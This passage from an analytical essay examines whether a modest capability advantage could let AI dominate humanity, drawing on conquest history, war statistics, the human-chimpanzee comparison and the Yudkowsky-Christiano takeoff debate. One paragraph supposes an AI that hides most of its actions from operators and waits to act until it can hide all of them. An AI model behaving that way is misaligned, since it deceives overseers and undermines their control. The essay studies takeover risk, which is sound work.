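Local allies did much of the fighting in Mexico. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital, alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule, so the claim that 500 men defeated an empire of millions is misleading. But Cortés had to win those allies over, and building coalitions is one of the abilities that people worry about in AI. Although his allies provided most of the strength, Spain ended up ruling Mexico, including Tlaxcala, which had joined the war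 to defeat a rival and kept some privileges for its help.

The three cases are also all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition came back. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Afonso failed to take Aden. These failures don't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which was only that such takeovers are occasionally possible, but they mean we can't use three famous victories to estimate how often a small force with a modest advantage wins.

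The conquests also do not show a critical level of capability. The Spaniards had steel, horses and ships both in Mexico, which they conquered, and in Florida, where their early expeditions failed. The outcome seems to have depended at least as much on whether they could capture a central government and recruit its enemies, and whether an epidemic was under way.

### Wars between strong and weak sides

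Three conquests are too few to show how often the stronger side wins, but political scientists have studied larger sets of wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied about 200 conflicts since 1800, many of them colonial wars or rebellions. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. He included a conflict only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A conflict would just qualify if one side had 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as the other.

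The stronger side won about 71% of these conflicts overall, but its success rate fell in every half-century.

| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 20% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% | 55% |

Arreguín-Toft's explanation is that the weaker side increasingly chose a strategy that the stronger side was poorly suited to fight. When both sides fought the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, as when guerrillas avoided battle against a regular army, the stronger side won only 37% of the time. Guerrillas who stay scattered keep a larger army from concentrating its fire, which is the source of its advantage under Lanchester's square law.

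Andrew Mack had argued in 1975 that will matters more. A guerrilla movement may be fighting for survival, while the large state has less at stake and its voters tire of the war. The two explanations are compatible, because avoiding battle gives the stronger side time to lose interest. In the Vietnam War, the United States could have gone on fighting for years but decided the aim wasn't worth it. North Vietnam then won without being able to threaten American territory. Such a loss is very different from being conquered, so the table is weaker evidence about dominance than it might seem.

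If Tullock's contest formula explained the stronger side's 71% win rate, with strength measured as population times soldiers, then strength would count for very little. The strength ratio was at least ten, so the exponent on strength could be no more than about 0.4. After 1950 the exponent would even be negative, as if greater strength made a side more likely to lose. These results are probably misleading, because wars aren't a random sample of disputes. A weak side that expects to lose badly will usually give in without fighting, so the wars that do happen include an unusual number in which the weaker side had good reason to hope.

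Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel avoided part of this problem in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) by studying military disputes between states, most of which never become wars. The standard measure of a state's strength combines its total population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, number of soldiers and military spending. Researchers usually compare two states by dividing one's score by the sum of both. Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio predicted how disputes ended barely better than guessing.

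They then trained machine-learning models on the same data, which could combine the ingredients in other ways. These models reduced prediction error by about ten times as much as the ratio did. So the data did contain useful information about who would win, but the standard formula did not capture most of it. Even the models can't predict many outcomes, partly because most disputes end in stalemate.

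Political scientists call this standard measure "capability", but nearly all of its components are resources. Like the troop counts used to fit contest formulas, it leaves out how well each side fights, so its poor predictions don't show that capability matters little in war. A sharp threshold would also be hard to find in such data, even if one existed.

### Rivals that coexisted

Researchers study extinctions and conquests more than rivalries in which neither side disappears, so it is easy to overestimate how often the more capable side becomes dominant. According to Kolodny and Feldman, modern humans and Neanderthals may have shared the Levant for tens of thousands of years before modern humans spread through Europe. If modern humans had a large inborn advantage, it took a very long time to have its full effect. A change in modern humans' culture or numbers would explain the delay more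 easily.

In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that conquest often ended states before 1945 but has hardly ever done so since. Small countries now survive beside neighbours many times stronger. Fazal credits an international norm against conquest, which protects weak states only while strong ones observe or enforce it. Conquest can also be undone after a long time, as when Spain lost Mexico after ruling it for three centuries.

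The Mapuche of southern Chile held out against the Spanish Empire, which had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. They had no central government for the Spaniards to capture, and they learned to fight on horseback. In 1641 Spain made a treaty that recognised their independence south of the Biobío River. Most of their territory stayed independent for another 240 years, until Chile and Argentina conquered it with the help of railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles.

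## What the human rise over other apes implies for AI

The Mapuche learned to ride and fight like their Spanish enemies, but chimpanzees couldn't copy any of the things that gave humans power over them. Writers on AI often use the chimpanzee case to argue that machines could dominate people after a fairly small improvement. The comparison shows that a modest change to a brain can eventually have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence that AI will make a similar jump, because it is a single case and AI already has much of the knowledge that humans took thousands of generations to build.

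### The argument and its strongest version

The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains in design.
2. Humans nevertheless have vastly more power than chimpanzees.
3. A modest gain in capability can therefore be enough for dominance.
4. AI could make such a gain quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They point out that humans and other apes all have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra "engineering" module that would explain how they reached the moon. They see the main difference as size, with the human brain three or four times as large. AI models can grow by that much in a short time. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8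 trillion, 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier.

Those figures also count against the simplest version of the argument. A 1,200-fold increase is more than six triplings, and none of them made AI dominant. Primates show a similar pattern. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees (other estimates put the second ratio nearer three). Only the second increase led to spaceflight. Tripling the size of a mind may matter a great deal, but apparently only from certain starting points.

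Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where those points are. In the strongest version of their argument, the missing piece could be something other than size. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they could communicate well enough or grasp abstract ideas, or when several abilities became good enough to work together. An AI could likewise be far better than early humans at most things but lack one ability, such as long-term memory, and improve suddenly once developers supply it.

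The third step is ambiguous, because a small difference in brain design might produce a large difference in capability. Human power over chimpanzees would then be less surprising. This is probably at least part of the explanation, since six-year-old children learned one task 23 times as fast as chimpanzees did. The case is therefore better evidence that a small change in design can lead to dominance than that a small gap in capability can.

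### A single case with a long delay

If greater intelligence generally led to dominance, we would expect smarter animals to dominate less intelligent ones among other species too. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for this pattern and doesn't find it. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't decide how leopards live. The essay tentatively suggests that a qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals, and leaves open whether another divide lies above us.

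A reader of the essay added that the smarter side doesn't always win, even when both sides understand the contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't steer will beat a clever opponent, who has to swerve to survive, so having fewer options can be an advantage in conflicts like this.

The timing of the human rise also weakens the argument for a threshold. Most human power came in the last few thousand years, without any comparable change in the brain. If our ancestors crossed a threshold in brain design, nearly all of its effects came much later. David Chapman goes further in *Better without AI*, writing that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. This is an exaggeration, because early humans cooked their food and had spread over much of the world long before they farmed.

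Yudkowsky and Soares warn that such a delay can end suddenly. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip. This is a good argument against waiting for visible signs, but it isn't evidence that AI is near the end of such a delay.

### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply to the argument is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture. These abilities are very valuable to a group over many generations, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once conditions changed and small improvements began to give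 an advantage, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available.

Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump overnight, although the products are no better. A company that cared about sales from the start would never have had such a jump.

AI developers do care about usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects them to make the easy improvements as they go. AI should then transform the economy before any AI could take over the world. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which means growth averaging about 19% a year before growth of 100%. At the time of the debate, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing by a little under 3% a year.

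Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, he imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many further doublings would fit into a year. He also puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

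Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because their abilities aren't general. The job takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and evolution never selected any animal for these. It selected our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. Natural selection works by adding genes, and there was time to add only a few. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee's mind can open up many fields at once. He grants that the path may look somewhat different when developers aim for generality on purpose.

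He also denies that a slightly worse version of a technology usually has a slightly smaller effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Similarly, no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AI might follow this pattern partly because governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI that was taking over wouldn't ask for their approval.

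Another possible cause is strategy. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have a reason to wait, and might act once it could hide all of them. Its behaviour would change abruptly even if its ability to hide things had improved gradually. Bargaining models of war have the same kind of threshold, where a state attacks once its chance of winning is high enough.

Alexander points out that both men chose examples that suited them. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane, and Christiano cites ships, computers and the world economy. Alexander was convinced that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't be given much weight. I think Christiano explains well why the human jump was so sudden, but his explanation doesn't refute all of Yudkowsky's point. An easy route from a chimpanzee-like mind to a very general one did exist, whether or not evolution was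 selecting for it. The implications for AI depend on whether developers will find any similar route before or after weaker systems have changed the world.

Events since the exchange fit Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would be useful first. By 2026 coding agents were doing a substantial part of OpenAI's own research tasks, and nothing resembling a takeover had happened. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without being fully general. Christiano complained at the time that Yudkowsky's view ruled out too little in advance. The test based on world output has no result yet.

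### Whether chimpanzees were close to having culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Ngo put about 50% on the first claim and 30% on the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the estimates are rough and many other things affect the speed.

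He then asked why no other animal has culture anywhere near as advanced as ours, and gave each of three explanations a rough probability of being the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful without better reasoning and social skills | 40% | An ability could suddenly become useful once others improve |
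| Culture would be useful, but evolution didn't select for it directly | 45% | The human jump may not repeat, as Christiano says |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better reasoning and social skills | 15% | Developers could add an ability quickly once others are in place |

Ngo gives slightly more weight to the explanations that favour a jump. He supports the one in the top row by pointing to the steep effect of copying accuracy, so that a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups, and some researchers think that living in larger groups drove the growth of our brains. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. If each became copyable at a different point, a species' total stock of skills could still grow gradually.

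The explanation based on selection also has a problem. If a little culture would have helped chimpanzees more than other kinds of cooperation have helped animals, it is odd that chimpanzee culture never developed further. Selection for language might be weak at first, because language is useless to a speaker without listeners, and listeners have to worry about lies. But other kinds of cooperation evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting with close relatives. Ngo still gives the selection explanation the most weight, because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills and succeeding within a few thousand years.

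Ngo doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Someone who had never seen cultural learning probably wouldn't have looked at a chimpanzee and predicted how much culture would help it. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. If researchers overlook an idea for a long time, it could also have a bigger effect when they find it, provided they have far more computing power by then. Developers may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure, in which case some important abilities would appear only as side effects, as they did in evolution.

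One of Ngo's footnotes supports Christiano. An animal has to be good at everything its survival depends on, while an AI with serious gaps can still be valuable because people can do the parts of the job that it can't. Developers can therefore sell an incomplete AI and keep improving it.

### Knowledge that AI already has

If humans owe their power to learning from each other, AI may already have had its equivalent of the human jump. Quintin Pope makes this kind of objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (A "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI's abilities.) He points out that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes pass information on. Humans escaped this limit through culture, which could make their sudden rise a special case.

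A language model starts with far more human knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* remarked that someone who had the code and computing power for one in 1950 could have done little with it, because there was no internet to train it on. Some of AI's recent progress has thus come from absorbing knowledge that people had already written down, and there is no second collection of that size to train on.

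Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AI had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They suggest memory and continual learning as candidates instead. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it. Pope describes a similar loss in animals. If developers found a way for models to keep learning from everything they do, AI might go through something like the start of human culture after all.

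AI models already retain a fair amount of what they learn. They can write notes for later use, and developers train new models on the work of older ones. Better memory might therefore improve AI by degrees, as writing and printing improved human culture.

Copying could give AI an important advantage over humans. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and even then the student never learns everything the teacher knows. A computer can copy a trained model exactly in minutes. In the simplest model of cumulative culture, knowledge levels off only because people make mistakes when they copy, so perfect copying would remove the limit.

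The larger gain would come from combining what different copies learn. If 1,000 copies each made one useful discovery a day, then after a year each would know 365 new things without sharing, or 365,000 if they shared everything. In practice, identical copies would often discover the same things, and merging what they have learned is much harder than duplicating a file. Nobody knows whether solving the merging problem would produce a jump or another steady improvement.

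### Authority, cooperation and numbers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to inferring power from intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel thinks that leaders like these, though competent, get their power mainly from authority that others accept.

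Defining capability without counting resources or authority avoids this confusion, but Patel's main point still holds, that people can differ greatly in ability without the most able dominating the rest. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete human ones through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more realistic than a single AI outwitting everyone.

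Readers replied that intelligence can be necessary for power without being sufficient. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. Ambition, charm and a taste for risk also matter, and an AI could have those too. Another said a single AI is already a collective, because it can run as many copies and share memories among them. A reader of a repost of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies that combined a physicist's understanding with a politician's and pursued the same goals without the rivalries that divide people.

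These replies seem right about numbers but too hasty about authority. Humans never needed chimpanzees to obey them or trade with them, because humans could get everything they needed from each other. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so even a large and united group of them would need people to cooperate, either willingly or because they had been deceived. The comparison with chimpanzees would be much closer if AI ran its own power stations and factories.

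The source of the advantage also affects what people can do about it. If an AI's strength came from thousands of copies working together, people could weaken it by restricting how many run and how freely they communicate, at least while they still controlled the computers. Limiting the number of copies would help little if the strength came from how capable a single copy was.

### How wide the human range is

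How quickly AI could go from ordinary human ability to far beyond it depends partly on how much people differ in ability. Yudkowsky has argued that we exaggerate these differences. On his scale, a mouse and a chimpanzee are far below us, while the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point. Human brains are very similar, so an AI that reached the level of the village idiot might soon pass Einstein.

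AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, presents evidence in *The range of human intelligence* that this range is wide. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the contestants scored zero while someone scored 100. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner takes.

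AI has also taken a long time to cross the human range in several games. It took about 49 years in chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 in Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Image recognition took much less time, though this was measured from an untrained adult's performance (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

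| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur | World class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champion | Better than any champion | 2–3 years |
| Mathematics problems | Frequent mistakes on primary-school problems | Olympiad gold medal | About 4 years |

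These times depend on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range. The range in chess is about 2,000 Elo points, so programs gained roughly 40 points a year. In October 2017, a new version of the Go program AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. That implies a gain of about 360 points in five months, while chess programs took about nine years to gain as much. Matches between versions of one program can exaggerate the difference, but progress clearly sped up. Christiano attributes such jumps to a large company entering a field where individual programmers had worked before.

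In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They settled on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Christiano's estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42 on International Math Olympiad problems in 2024, which met the silver standard. A year later it reached gold with 35, one seven-point problem more, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. Only about 8% of contestants do that well, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced a gold-level result the same month. Its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims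 IMO gold medal*, describes progress from problems that take top humans about six seconds to ones that take them about 100 minutes. By 2026, AI was producing groundbreaking results in mathematical research.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so by their own rule he earned one "bit" of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained much less, because both had expected failure. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about fields where many companies already compete, since few people had invested in automated proof before.

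So a wide range doesn't guarantee a slow crossing. AI crossed the range in mathematics in about a tenth of the time it took in chess, and it kept improving past the level of the best students. Still, even the quickest crossings in the table took years, far longer than the hours or days of the most extreme predictions. These are also specific skills, and crossing the range in general ability could take a different amount of time.

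AI Impacts cautions against reading much into human differences. Every generation has new harmful mutations, which would make people differ in ability whether or not better brains are easy to design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. For the same reason, the similarity of human brains doesn't show that an AI at the village idiot's level is close to Einstein's.

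### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the argument is about the accumulation of knowledge. At least once, modest changes to a brain allowed individuals to build on each other's discoveries, and their descendants eventually dominated every other ape. Something similar could happen with AI if it lacks an ability it needs to build on its own discoveries and developers then add that ability. Computers could also make the delay between gaining the ability and becoming dominant much shorter than it was for humans. But we can't infer from the human case how likely this is or when it would happen. The human case also doesn't show that an AI slightly better than people at most tasks would dominate them while it still depended on their cooperation.

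This version would look less plausible if developers gave AI good long-term memory and continual learning, but its progress on long, varied tasks stayed on the earlier trend. It would also look less plausible if a thousand cooperating copies achieved little more than a few copies with the same total computing power. Christiano's view that weaker AI transforms the world first would gain support if world output doubled in four years while people could still overrule and replace the AI systems doing the work.

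Evidence about our extinct relatives could weaken the argument too. *Homo erectus* had a brain larger than a chimpanzee's but smaller than ours. Alexander notes that the species spread across most of the Old World but was less dominant than modern humans. If more such evidence showed that power rose in step with brains and culture, there would be less reason to think that our ancestors crossed a threshold.
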